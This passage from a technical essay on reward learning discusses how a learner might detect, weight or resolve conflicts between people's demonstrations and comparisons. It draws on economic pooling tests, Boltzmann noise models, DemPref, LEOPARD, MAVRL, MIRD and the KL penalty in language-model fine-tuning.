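3. Fit one set of weights to both sources, along with a number for how noisy one source is relative to the other.
4. Calculate 2 × [(log-likelihood of demonstrations + log-likelihood of comparisons) − joint log-likelihood].

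Suppose there are five features, and the separate fits have log-likelihoods of −410 and −380, while the joint fit has −801. The separate fits add up to −790, so sharing the weights lowers the log-likelihood by 11. The test statistic is twice that, 22. The test has four degrees of freedom because the separate fits use ten weights, while the joint fit uses six parameters (five weights and one noise ratio). If the same weights lay behind both sources, the statistic would exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time and 22 about 0.02% of the time, so noise alone is a very poor explanation of this conflict.

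When the test rejects a shared set of weights, economists can give the disputed features separate weights for each source and keep the other weights shared. This shows which features the sources disagree about, but not which source is wrong.

The lane-change example has only one number to estimate, so a difference in noise can explain any difference in size but not a difference in sign. The separate fits have log-likelihoods of −36.7 each, or −73.4 in total. The best joint fit reaches only −106, and it can do so in two ways: either d is +1 and the driver answered the comparisons at random, or d is −1 and the driver changed lanes at random. Both are implausible for someone who made the same choice 88 times out of 100. The statistic is 65. The usual thresholds don't apply when there is only one number to share, but chance can't plausibly explain a value that large.

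### What economists found

Allowing for noise can make an apparent conflict disappear. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* compares people's real choices of recreation sites with the same people's choices among hypothetical ones. The preferences looked different when the researchers fitted a model to each set of choices separately, but similar when they fitted both sets jointly and estimated how noisy one was relative to the other.

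In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada found a gap between the real choices and survey answers of people travelling by train, bus or car. On business trips, real choices implied that an hour saved was worth about 1,500 yen, while survey answers implied about 400 yen. The combined estimate was 560 yen. The two sources had about the same amount of noise, so noise did not explain the gap. Morikawa and colleagues report no pooling test, but their published log-likelihoods give a statistic of 14.3 on 3 degrees of freedom, well above the 5% threshold of 7.81.

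However, that conflict may not exist within any one traveller. The data on real trips came from passengers on all three kinds of transport, whereas the survey answers came only from bus and car passengers. Each of those bus and car passengers also answered questions about up to four scenarios, and if one person's answers shared the same errors, the test would overstate the evidence against a common set of weights.

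Herriges, Kling and Azevedo (1999), in *Linking Revealed and Stated Preferences to Test External Validity*, found no significant conflict between what 278 Iowa households did and what they said they would do. The households had taken an average of 8.2 trips to nearby wetlands, at about $30 each, and said they would have taken 2.7 if the average cost had been $57. One set of preferences could explain both figures. The errors in the two sources were strongly correlated (0.67), so households that visited more often than the model predicted also tended to say they would visit more often than predicted at the higher cost. Learners that combine the two sources usually assume independent errors, but Herriges and colleagues had to include the correlation in their model.

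Herriges and colleagues also question the common practice of treating real choices as the truth and testing survey answers against them. Researchers have to estimate what a trip costs, and they themselves assumed that an hour of travel costs an employed person a quarter of their hourly wage. If the real choices and survey answers had disagreed, respondents might have ignored their budgets or misunderstood the question, but the researchers might equally have got the cost of the trip wrong. Designers of reward learners face the same problem when they treat either demonstrations or comparisons as the standard for judging the other.

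Whether the data appear to conflict can also depend on what else the model includes. An earlier analysis of one data set on moose hunters in Canada found the hunters' trips and survey answers consistent, but it did not allow for unrecorded influences on their choices. *Identifying demand parameters in the presence of unobservables* (von Haefen and Phaneuf, 2008) reanalysed that data set and a second one, allowing for such influences. According to Helveston and colleagues, this analysis rejected pooling, which means treating the trips and survey answers as products of the same preferences.

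A statistically significant conflict may still be too small to matter. *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* reports that Dutch consumers' ratings of yoghurts implied significantly different preferences from their choices, but that the two were very strongly correlated. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant. If a driver made 88.1% of their lane changes fast and picked the fast clip 89.1% of the time, no passenger would notice the difference, but 10,000 records of each type would be enough to reject a single d at the 5% level (with β fixed at 1).

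### When the test gives the wrong answer

Helveston and colleagues checked the test on simulated car buyers, for whom they knew the true value of each feature. They biased the purchase data by hiding a feature such as styling, which makes a car both more attractive and more expensive. Buyers then seem not to mind high prices, so an analyst who can't see the styling overestimates what they would pay for other features. They biased the survey answers by doubling or halving the value that respondents put on a feature.

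They ran each case 1,000 times at a 10% significance level, so the test should reject pooling about 10% of the time when the two sources agree. In one version, each buyer chose from a different set of cars. In the other, all 1,000 buyers chose from the same 15.

| Purchases | Survey answers | Rejections, many sets of cars | Rejections, one set of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 11% | 81% |
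| Accurate | Value doubled | 100% | 92% |
| Value overestimated | Value halved | 100% | 97% |
| Value overestimated | Value doubled | 12% | 80% |

With many sets of cars, the test worked as intended in the first two rows. In the last row, the estimates from both sources were about twice the feature's true value, and the test rarely flagged a problem. Agreement between demonstrations and comparisons is equally weak evidence that the model is right if they share a bias. For example, a driver who wrongly believes that following closely is safe will leave short gaps and also prefer clips with short gaps.

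In the third row, the test always rejected pooling, but the pooled estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from either source alone because the two errors partly cancelled. Rejection therefore shows that the sources disagree, but it does not show that combining them makes the estimate worse.

The last column shows a different problem, which arises when everyone chooses from the same 15 cars. The hidden styling of each car then influences all the buyers in the same way, so their choices are not independent. The test assumes that they are, and it usually finds a conflict even when there is none. Using more varied sets of cars would solve this, but adding buyers would not. The same problem could arise when someone compares a hundred demonstrations collected at one desk with judgments of clips from many desks.

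Economists who combine purchase data with stated preferences have paid little attention to hidden features. In the 29 earlier projects that Helveston and colleagues reviewed, only von Haefen and Phaneuf considered that these features might have biased the purchase data.

### A robot with no good explanation

A robot can also check its human model for faults while it learns. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm estimate β together with the reward weights. The estimate of β is high if some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, and low if the behaviour looks poor under every set of weights the robot can represent. A low estimate suggests that the person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features.

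Doubling all the weights and halving β would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights to make β comparable between explanations. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the weights and β together.

In their example, a robot moves a cup from a shelf to a table, and its model has three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the robot assigned a high probability to the correct weights and to the highest β. When a real person demonstrated the same task less steadily, it still found the correct weights, but with a lower β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The robot spread its probability almost evenly over all the weights,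 at the lowest values of β.

When even the best explanation has a low β, the robot can ask for clarification or disregard the input. In another example, a person kept pushing the arm to hold a cup upright, but the robot could represent only distance from the table. With a fixed β, it treated the pushes as evidence about the preferred distance from the table, and its path began to oscillate. When it estimated β, it largely ignored the pushes and moved smoothly. It still didn't learn to keep the cup upright, but it avoided learning a false preference about distance from the table.

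This method would detect the conflict in the lane-change example only if the robot considered both signals together. The drives alone fit a preference for the fast change with β = 1, and the answers alone fit a preference for the cautious one with β = 1, so neither looks suspicious. Together they give β = 0, which predicts that the driver is equally likely to choose either option. The ordinary combined learner made the same prediction when it reached d = 0. But d = 0 means that the driver doesn't care how the car changes lanes, so the robot would have no reason to look for something it had missed. It would have a reason with β = 0, which means that neither preference explains the driver's choices.

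A low β is still ambiguous, because it could also come from a careless person. Bobu and colleagues also point out that a robot with many features may explain someone's behaviour quite well using the wrong ones, and mistake a missing feature for a little noise. A missing feature becomes easier to detect as the robot receives more input, since each piece may fit some reward while no single reward fits them all. Their experiments involved only arm movements and a few features, so it's unclear how well the method would work for something like a language model's reward.

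### Why behaviour cannot locate the fault

There is a general reason why none of these methods identifies which assumption is false. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour would therefore not be enough to infer what the person wants.

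The driver who makes 88% of their lane changes fast may want to save time and usually act accordingly, or may want caution and usually do the opposite. The Boltzmann formula gives exactly the same probabilities for the first explanation (d = +1, β = +1) as for the second (d = −1, β = −1).

The pooling test detects a conflict between the driving and the answers only because it rules out negative values of β, and so assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer. If β could be negative, a d of +1 with a driver who answers every comparison against their own preference would fit all 200 records as well as the two separate fits do, and the statistic would fall from 65 to 0. A d of −1 with a driver who drives against their own preference would fit equally well.

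Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out implausible explanations like the backwards driver by preferring simpler ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, are among the simplest possible.

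A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and their results about simplicity also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. But they don't need this claim to show that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

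Adding comparisons to demonstrations doesn't avoid the problem, since answering a question is also behaviour. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes doesn't fully solve it either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments about their own values change with something as minor as question order.

They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't provide. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they seem to share many of these assumptions. The checks in the first table need them too. If an easier-to-move arm brings a person's demonstrations closer to their comparisons, effort is a good explanation only if we assume that the new arm did not change how much the person cares about the laptop.

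### How much does a small error matter?

Any assumptions a designer adds are likely to be slightly wrong, so it matters how far a small error in the human model can shift the inferred reward. In the laptop example, the learner left out the effort of moving the arm and attributed its influence to risk instead. The resulting error in the weight on risk is

cost per unit of effort × extra effort of the detour ÷ risk avoided by the detour

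With the original numbers, the error is 2 × 2 ÷ 1 = 4, which turns the true weight of −3 into +1. If the detour avoided only a tenth of a unit of risk, the same omission would produce an error of 40 and a weight of +37. The learner makes the same mistake about the person in both cases. The distance between two estimates is therefore a poor measure of how wrong the model of the human is, because it also depends on the options the person had.

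Overestimating β can do more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward remains one of the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose someone picks an option that is one point worse than the only alternative. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 27% if the learner assumes β = 1, but only 0.005% if it assumes β = 10, so a single mistake could almost rule out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing too low when in doubt, which limits overconfidence.

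### Learning people's biases from data

A learner could try to discover a person's biases instead of relying on a designer to list them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, in which a flexible planner starts close to the Boltzmann rule and then adapts to the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational. Starting near the Boltzmann rule is still a normative assumption, because it presumes that the person is roughly rational. That assumption would rule out the backwards driver, but it could also mislead the learner about someone with large biases.

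The other approach is to watch people pursue a goal the learner already knows. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the learner first estimates β from feedback on four known reward functions, with five pieces for each. Using this fitted β improved the learner's estimates even when the simulated people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann rule doesn't describe.

Giving people known goals could also help locate the cause of a conflict. A researcher could tell people exactly how many points a robot arm loses for passing over the laptop, then collect both demonstrations and comparisons. If the learner inferred the correct weight from the comparisons but not from the demonstrations, its model of how people demonstrate would be wrong. This test would work well when the cause is limited skill, and also when it is effort, if people minded the effort as much as usual. It would reveal much less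 about Alice, because paying her to choose as if she preferred toast would not show whether she eats cake out of weakness or because she likes it better.

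## Can a learner weight or order the two signals so that the better one prevails?

If people and the learner are given the same goal, the learner can also measure how reliable people are at each type of feedback. It can then weight one type more heavily than the other by giving each its own β. The higher the β, the more a single choice changes the learner's estimate of the reward.

### Measuring β for each type of feedback

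Ghosal and colleagues call this step calibration, and pick the β that makes the feedback most probable. Suppose researchers tell the driver in the lane-change example that the fast change is worth 2 points more than the cautious one. The Boltzmann rule then gives

β = ½ × ln(share of correct choices ÷ share of wrong choices)

If the driver manages the fast change in 73% of attempts, β for demonstrations is about 0.5. If they pick the fast clip in 98% of comparisons, β for comparisons is about 2.

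These numbers determine how much each later record counts. Suppose the learner is deciding between d = +1 and d = −1. One record that favours the fast change multiplies the odds of d = +1 by exp(2β), which is about 2.7 for a drive and 55 for an answer, so one answer counts as much as four drives.

Overestimating β is again more dangerous than underestimating it, which only wastes information. If the learner assumes β = 10 for demonstrations, one accidental fast change by a driver who wants caution multiplies the odds of d = +1 by nearly 500 million, and the learner would need ten correct comparisons at β = 1 to cancel it.

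Ghosal and colleagues found this asymmetry in simulations on a grid of coloured squares, where each colour added or subtracted points. They measured regret, the share of the attainable reward that a robot loses by following the inferred reward function (0 is no loss, and 1 is as bad as moving at random). When the simulated people were much noisier than the default of β = 1 implies, a learner with a fitted β had far lower regret than one with the default, and did about as well as one that was given the true β. When people were more reliable than the default implies, using the default made the weights less accurate but barely increased regret.

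### Biases that look like noise

A fitted β helps with some systematic biases more than others. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalued later rewards (myopia), people who paid too much attention to the most intense moment of a route, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of a good outcome. When these people gave demonstrations, a fitted β lowered regret for the first two biases but not for the third. With the first two combined, regret fell from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a learner given an exact model of the people's biases. These figures have wide margins of error, about 0.1 each.

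This is partly because roughly the same β fits a myopic person whatever their goal, so a value measured on known goals also works for an unknown one. For an optimist, the best β varies with the goal.

The other difficulty is that a strong bias can make different goals hard to tell apart from behaviour. When the simulated people were extremely myopic, the Boltzmann rule with a fitted β predicted their behaviour almost perfectly under many different reward functions. The learner using this rule still made worse choices than one that accounted for the myopia. A good fit to the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the right reward.

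Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They gave demonstrations by steering a dot across the grid with arrow keys at six steps a second. If they pressed nothing in time, the dot kept moving in its last direction. For each comparison, they saw two finished routes, with no time limit and a count of the time each route spent on every colour. The researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth.

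The fitted β did better than the default for demonstrations (p = .02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = .34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = .0001), because it could avoid asking for demonstrations that people were bad at giving. These p-values may overstate the evidence, since the 35 trials came from only seven people. The researchers also made the demonstrations hard on purpose, and everyone was pursuing an assigned goal, so there was no reason to expect the two types of feedback to conflict.

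### A β that falls to zero

Calibration is awkward outside a laboratory because, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, it requires getting a person to adopt a chosen reward function. They note that a designer could instead fit β to ordinary feedback without knowing the reward. This is more convenient, but it can go badly wrong when the signals disagree.

The driver made 88 of 100 lane changes fast and picked the cautious clip in 88 of 100 comparisons. Suppose the learner is free to choose d and a separate β for each type, as long as neither β is negative. A positive d explains the drives, but it makes the answers less probable than coin flips unless β for the answers is 0. A negative d has the same problem with the drives. These are the learner's options:

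| Explanation | d | β for drives | β for answers | Probability of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver doesn't care | 0 | any | any | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| The answers are random | +1 | 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| The drives are random | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |

The last two are the same fits that did badly in the pooling test, but a learner that has to use a single d has no better option. It will discard one signal entirely, and the data don't favour either choice. If its software searches for the best fit from a starting guess, that guess may determine how the car drives.

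A small difference in the amount of data breaks the tie. With 110 drives and 100 answers in the same proportions, discarding the answers is 26 times more probable than discarding the drives.

Consistency also breaks the tie, which is more worrying, because a biased signal can be very consistent. In the laptop example, the person demonstrated the direct path 73% of the time and preferred the detour in 95% of comparisons. A learner with equal amounts of both would correctly discard the demonstrations. But suppose the arm is twice as hard to move, so that each unit of effort subtracts 4 points instead of 2. The direct path then scores −7 and the detour −12, and the person demonstrates the direct path more than 99% of the time. The demonstrations are now the more consistent signal, because the extra effort that distorts them also makes them more uniform. With 100 records of each type, the data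 favour discarding the comparisons by more than a million to one, and the learner wrongly concludes that the person likes carrying coffee over laptops.

A designer who looks only at the inferred reward won't notice any of this. They would notice it if they checked the fitted values of β, since a β of 0 is hard to believe for someone who gave the same answer 88 times out of 100.

Measuring β beforehand keeps it from falling to zero, but it doesn't settle the conflict. With the calibrated values of 0.5 for drives and 2 for answers, the driver's 200 records give a pooled d of about −0.3, so the car changes lanes cautiously. The answers prevail because the driver was better at answering questions about an assigned goal than at driving toward it. That doesn't show that their answers reflect their own goal better than their driving does. A clumsy driver could still care more about time than they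 admit when watching clips.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

A learner can also use the two signals in a fixed order. Palan and colleagues named their version DemPref, and Bıyık and colleagues developed it further. Both teams consider demonstrations rich but imprecise, and comparisons precise but slow to find roughly the right region of possible weights. DemPref therefore forms its first belief about the weights from demonstrations and refines it with comparisons.

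DemPref uses comparisons after demonstrations, but Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whichever data come first. A hundred drives followed by a hundred answers lead to d = 0 if both have the same β. Comparisons can prevail in DemPref mainly because demonstrations have a low β. Bıyık and colleagues set it to 0.02 in most of their experiments, while their standard formula for comparisons amounts to β = 1. On the lane-change scale, a drive then multiplies the odds by 1.04 and an answer by 7.4, so it takes 50 drives to balance one answer.

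The order does affect which questions the robot asks. Bıyık and colleagues choose each question to maximise

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

The second term rules out questions that people can't answer. For example, a car that is unsure whether to merge at 20 or 30 mph could split the range by asking whether someone prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but nobody could tell the difference.

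Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. They split the total into two parts:

information from the demonstrations + further information from the answers

The first part is the same no matter when the demonstrations arrive. Seeing the demonstrations before choosing its questions can only help the robot with the second part, because it can then avoid asking about things it already knows.

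The proof requires the demonstrations to be the same whether they come before or after the questions, and the Boltzmann model to be correct, with one set of weights behind both types of feedback. It also leaves a gap when the robot asks several questions, because the robot picks them one at a time, each for its immediate value. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy method is not guaranteed to come close to the best series, so a series chosen without seeing the demonstrations could in principle be more informative.

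They also tested the order in four simulated tasks, with one demonstration and 15 questions. Starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. The demonstration was the best trajectory among those in 500,000 candidate questions, so this result is weak evidence about the clumsy demonstrations people give with real robots.

Starting with demonstrations can hide a conflict between the two signals. If the robot assumes β = 1 for the driver's 100 lane changes, it becomes confident that d is close to +1 and calculates that asking the driver to compare the two manoeuvres would provide only about 0.007 bits of information. It would therefore probably skip the question, and might never learn that the driver prefers the cautious clip.

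Ghosal and colleagues object to starting with demonstrations for a different reason. They found that comparisons teach the learner more when people are very unreliable. Someone choosing almost at random among all possible routes will usually produce one that reveals little about their goal, but the learner can ask them to compare two routes that would reveal a lot. In one simulation, people were poor at demonstrating (β = 0.1) and good at comparing (β = 10). Using the correct β values to choose the type of question mattered a great deal there, because a learner that assumed β = 1 for everything underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons.

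The objection is compatible with the proof because the two address different questions. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the robot will get the demonstrations anyway and ask when it should use them, while Ghosal and colleagues ask whether it should request them at all. Bıyık and colleagues agree that once a robot can request several types of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative each type is and how hard it is to collect.

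### What a language model keeps from its demonstrations

Standard language model training also uses demonstrations before preferences, but the reasoning behind DemPref doesn't apply there, because the demonstrations are never used as evidence about a reward. They influence the final model only through the starting point they provide for preference training and the penalty for drifting away from it.

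It's possible to work out how much survives. Developers usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the fine-tuned one, multiply it by a strength λ and subtract it from the score. The model with the best balance of score and penalty gives each answer the probability

P(answer) ∝ P(answer from the fine-tuned model) × exp(score ÷ λ)

Suppose annotators write short answers 88% of the time, but a reward model trained on their comparisons scores long answers 2 points higher. The fine-tuned model starts out writing short answers 88% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the result depends on λ:

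| Strength of penalty (λ) | Short answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | almost none |

With λ = 1, this is the same as the multiplication rule, and the model has no preference about length. With a weaker penalty, the model follows the comparisons. λ therefore sets the relative weight of the two signals, as the ratio between two values of β does, although developers may choose its value for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent or stopping the model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

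The penalty preserves the demonstrations best when the reward model gives two answers the same score. The new model then produces them in the same proportions as the fine-tuned model. An answer that the fine-tuned model would never give also still has zero probability, however high its score. But the penalty isn't specific to what annotators wrote, because it preserves all the fine-tuned model's tendencies, including those it learned from web text before it saw any demonstrations.

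Repeated training can gradually remove this protection. Suppose developers run three rounds with λ = 1, each time measuring drift from the latest version of the model. The share of short answers falls from 88% to 50%, then to 12%, then to 2%. The penalty is the same in every round, but by the end the annotators' writing has almost no influence on length.

### Learning from both at once

A learner that trains on both types throughout doesn't have a second stage in which to forget the first. Brown, Ek and Mullins criticise the usual sequence because a learner may forget information that only the demonstrations contain, or never use it. Their alternative, LEOPARD, turns all feedback into rankings. A comparison ranks one clip above another, and a good demonstration ranks above everything the machine has done so far. The learner models each ranked item as a choice over everything below it:

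P(item) = exp(β × its reward) ÷ [exp(β × its reward) + the sum of exp(β × reward) over everything ranked below it]

They compared LEOPARD with an older form of inverse reinforcement learning followed by training on comparisons. They also ran the older method on demonstrations alone. These are the average final rewards in four simulated tasks, with the older method's best settings for each task:

| Task | LEOPARD, both types | Demonstrations, then comparisons | Demonstrations only (older method) |
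|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (Half Cheetah) | 5,650 | 1,540 | 1,790 |
| Walk along a cliff | 670 | 1 | 849 |
| Spacecraft landing | −140 | −1,720 | −159 |
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 2,630 | −766 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD outperformed the sequence by a wide margin, but the last column shows that the older method also did better without its second stage in all four tasks. We'd expect this if training on comparisons made the learner lose what it had learned from demonstrations, but the demonstrations-only runs also had twice as many demonstrations. LEOPARD had an advantage too, because it used a ranking of the demonstrations that the older method couldn't use.

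LEOPARD still has to weight the two types. Brown, Ek and Mullins weight them roughly by the amount of data, reasoning that a thousand comparisons should count for more than one demonstration. This is sensible when both types reflect the same goal, but when they conflict, whichever type the designer collected more of prevails.

LEOPARD's total ranking loss, which measures how badly the reward function fits the rankings, could also help a designer notice a conflict. If the loss falls below ln 2 (about 0.69), the reward function provably agrees with every ranking it was given. If the driver demonstrates fast changes and prefers cautious ones, no reward function can agree with both, so the loss can't fall below ln 2. A single careless answer that contradicts another has the same effect, so a high loss is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a systematic conflict.

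In MAVRL, Baur and colleagues train one neural network on all types of feedback together. The network estimates the reward of each step and how uncertain that estimate is, and a separate formula for each type of feedback links those rewards to what the person did. On a grid with a cliff, where a near-perfect program scores 100, MAVRL scored 100 with all four types of feedback. Learning a separate reward function from each type and averaging the functions scored 55. On the spacecraft task, MAVRL scored 94 and averaging scored 60. Reward functions learned separately can be on different scales, so an average may give one type of feedback far more influence than another.

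Baur and colleagues say an advantage of MAVRL is that nobody has to choose how much each type of feedback should count. But the designer still has to choose β for each type, which has much the same effect. Their grid tasks used a β of 10 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons. With those values, the driver's 100 drives and 100 answers give d = +0.03 with a standard error of about 0.01, so the learner assigns a high probability to the driver preferring the fast change. If we swap the two values, it assigns an equally high probability to the driver preferring the cautious one.

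They suggest that a learner could infer these settings too, starting from plausible assumptions about how noisy people are. The learner can discard a signal, as it did with the driver, only if those assumptions allow a β near zero. Otherwise, it has to compromise between the drives and the answers again.

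## What can a learner do when it cannot tell which signal to trust?

Weighting one signal above the other makes sense only if the learner has a reason to trust it more. Without such a reason, the learner can lower its confidence in both and act cautiously, or it can ask the person.

### Trusting both signals less

The simplest way to discount evidence is to raise each likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1 before multiplying them, which statisticians call tempering. With t = 0.1, a hundred records count as ten. Tempering leaves each estimate unchanged but makes the learner less sure of it, whereas halving β would double both estimates in the lane-change example.

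The square-root version of multiplying, which left the driver's estimate at d = 0, was tempering with t = ½. Smaller powers widen the belief further without moving it. For two bell-shaped estimates with variance σ², tempering multiplies the whole exponent by t, so the variance of the combined belief grows from σ²/2 to σ²/2t while its peak stays at the midpoint. The driver's 100 drives and 100 answers give the same pattern:

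| Power t | Standard deviation of the belief about d | How much more probable d = 0 is than d = +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 10³⁸ times |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 5,900 times |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.4 times |

With t = 0.01, the learner treats both of the original estimates as plausible. But it also discards 99% of its evidence, and its posterior still peaks at indifference, even though the driver was never indifferent. Tempering one signal more than the other would move the peak, but that is just another way of weighting the signals.

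Tempering also weakens conclusions that both signals support. If the driving and the answers both show that the driver hates hard braking, a tempered learner is less sure of this than an untempered one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar problem with an untempered Gaussian belief that was too wide. One of their reward functions gave cake a weight of 1 and the other about 0.1, so both favoured baking a cake. The combined belief had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so their cautious agent did not bake one.

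### What an hour is worth to Alice

Alice's flights show what a better kind of uncertainty would look like. Her words gave weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which means that an hour is worth $9 to her. Her bookings gave the reverse, which makes an hour worth about 11 cents. Each flight is the best choice for some range of values:

| Flight | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
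| $2, 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6, 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9, 1 hour | more than $3 |

Under the averaged weights, an hour is worth $1, so the $2 flight scored best. Tempering wouldn't change that booking, because a flight's expected score depends only on the average weights.

Now suppose the assistant believes that either Alice's words or her bookings are exactly right, with even odds. The $2 flight is still its best guess, with an expected score of −35. If it asks her first and learns which signal is right, it can book a flight that scores −18, so asking gains 17 points. An assistant that relied on the averaged weights would miss this gain.

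### Four requirements

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties that a belief should have when two reward functions conflict:

- It should allow for the possibility that each source is right about some features. If Alice's words are right about time and her bookings are right about money, the true weights are −9 and −9, and the belief should include them.
- It should include every trade-off between the two sources, so that none of the four flights is ruled out.
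- It should be informative. Where both reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the combined belief should lead to it as well.
- It should give the behaviours that the two sources recommend about equal weight, even if one source happens to use larger numbers.

The first and third requirements conflict. Suppose one reward function gives cake 3 points and toast nothing, the other gives toast 3 points and cake nothing, and both give pasta 1 point. An agent following either function would not make pasta, so an informative belief rules pasta out. But if each source is wrong about the dish it scores highest, cake and toast are both worth nothing and pasta is the best meal. None of the seven methods that Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared satisfies all four requirements in their strongest form.

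### Mixing behaviour instead of weights

Their main proposal, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes what the two reward functions would lead an agent to *do*, and then works backwards to a reward:

1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each one comes from an agent following the first reward function with probability b, and from an agent following the second one otherwise.
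3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.
4. Repeat with new values of b. The resulting collection of reward functions is the learner's belief.

The method comes with a guarantee. The inverse reinforcement learning in step 3 finds a reward function that reproduces the average features of the simulated trajectories. If the person's true reward is a weighted sum of those features, an agent following the inferred reward earns

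share from the first × true score of the first behaviour + share from the second × true score of the second behaviour

An agent that mixes the behaviours suggested by the two signals does at least as well as if it had followed the worse signal, because an average of two numbers can't be lower than the smaller one. If the first behaviour is truly worth 10 points and the second 4, a mixture with a quarter share of the first is worth 5.5, and no mixture is worth less than 4.

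This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. In the flight example, almost all the simulated trips use the cheapest flight or the fastest one. To reproduce an even mixture of the two, a reward function has to score both above the flights in between. Only positive weights do this, which would mean that Alice enjoys paying and sitting on planes. If her true weights are −5 and −5, the cheapest and fastest flights both score −50, while the $2 flight scores −35. Simple averaging would have served her better, even though the guarantee holds.

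Those positive weights would be even worse with a new list of flights, since an assistant that used them would book a 20-hour flight for $20. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner simulated the behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that matching behaviour is not enough if the learner will use the reward in another environment, and that MIRD can miss intermediate trade-offs when the sources disagree about more than one feature.

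MIRD-IF, a variant of MIRD, treats features independently. It simulates agents with every combination of the disputed weights, which for Alice means adding (−1, −1) and (−9, −9) to the original two pairs. Both additions favour the $2 flight, and some mixtures favour the $6 one, so all four flights remain possible. MIRD-IF is less informative than MIRD, and the number of combinations doubles with each disputed feature, so ten disputed features would require 1,024.

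### Making dough and waiting

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or avocado toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. It can't undo any of these steps. The agent chooses actions by

value of the action − λ × average loss of future reward compared with doing nothing

The average is over all the reward functions in the agent's belief, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. An action that makes cake impossible counts as a loss under every reward function that favours cake.

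In the main test, one reward function favoured only cake and the other only toast. The sensible course is to make dough, which both dishes need, and then wait until someone says which to make. The test gave toast a weight of 1 and varied the weight on cake from 0.01 to 0.7 to see whether the larger weight would determine the outcome. Simply adding the two reward functions always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour toast, and often made dough and waited. Sometimes they did nothing, because step 3 can produce a reward function that penalises dough.

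When pasta was also worth a point, MIRD made dough and gave up the chance of pasta, while MIRD-IF left the flour alone. Whether MIRD-IF was wisely cautious or just unhelpful depends on whether the sources are wrong about whole goals or about single features. The agent can't determine this from the conflict.

The kitchen is a toy setting. The agent had an exact model of what every action would do, the researchers wrote most of the reward functions by hand, and they ran each test only five times. No person gave any demonstrations or comparisons, and the agent did not ask its question, which the researchers left for future work. MIRD also has to run inverse reinforcement learning again for every reward function in its belief, which could require too much computation in a realistic task.

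Waiting for an answer also wastes unusually little time in this kitchen, because dough is useful whatever the answer is. A car approaching its exit behind a slow lorry has no similarly useful action to take while it waits. If it stays behind the lorry until the passenger answers, it has in effect made the cautious choice.

### Asking the person to settle it

If the learner can ask questions, it could show the driver one of their own fast lane changes next to the cautious clip they preferred, and ask whether they stand by both choices. Nobody seems to have tried this with demonstrations and comparisons, but economists have done something similar with gambles, where people often contradict themselves when the same options appear in a different format.

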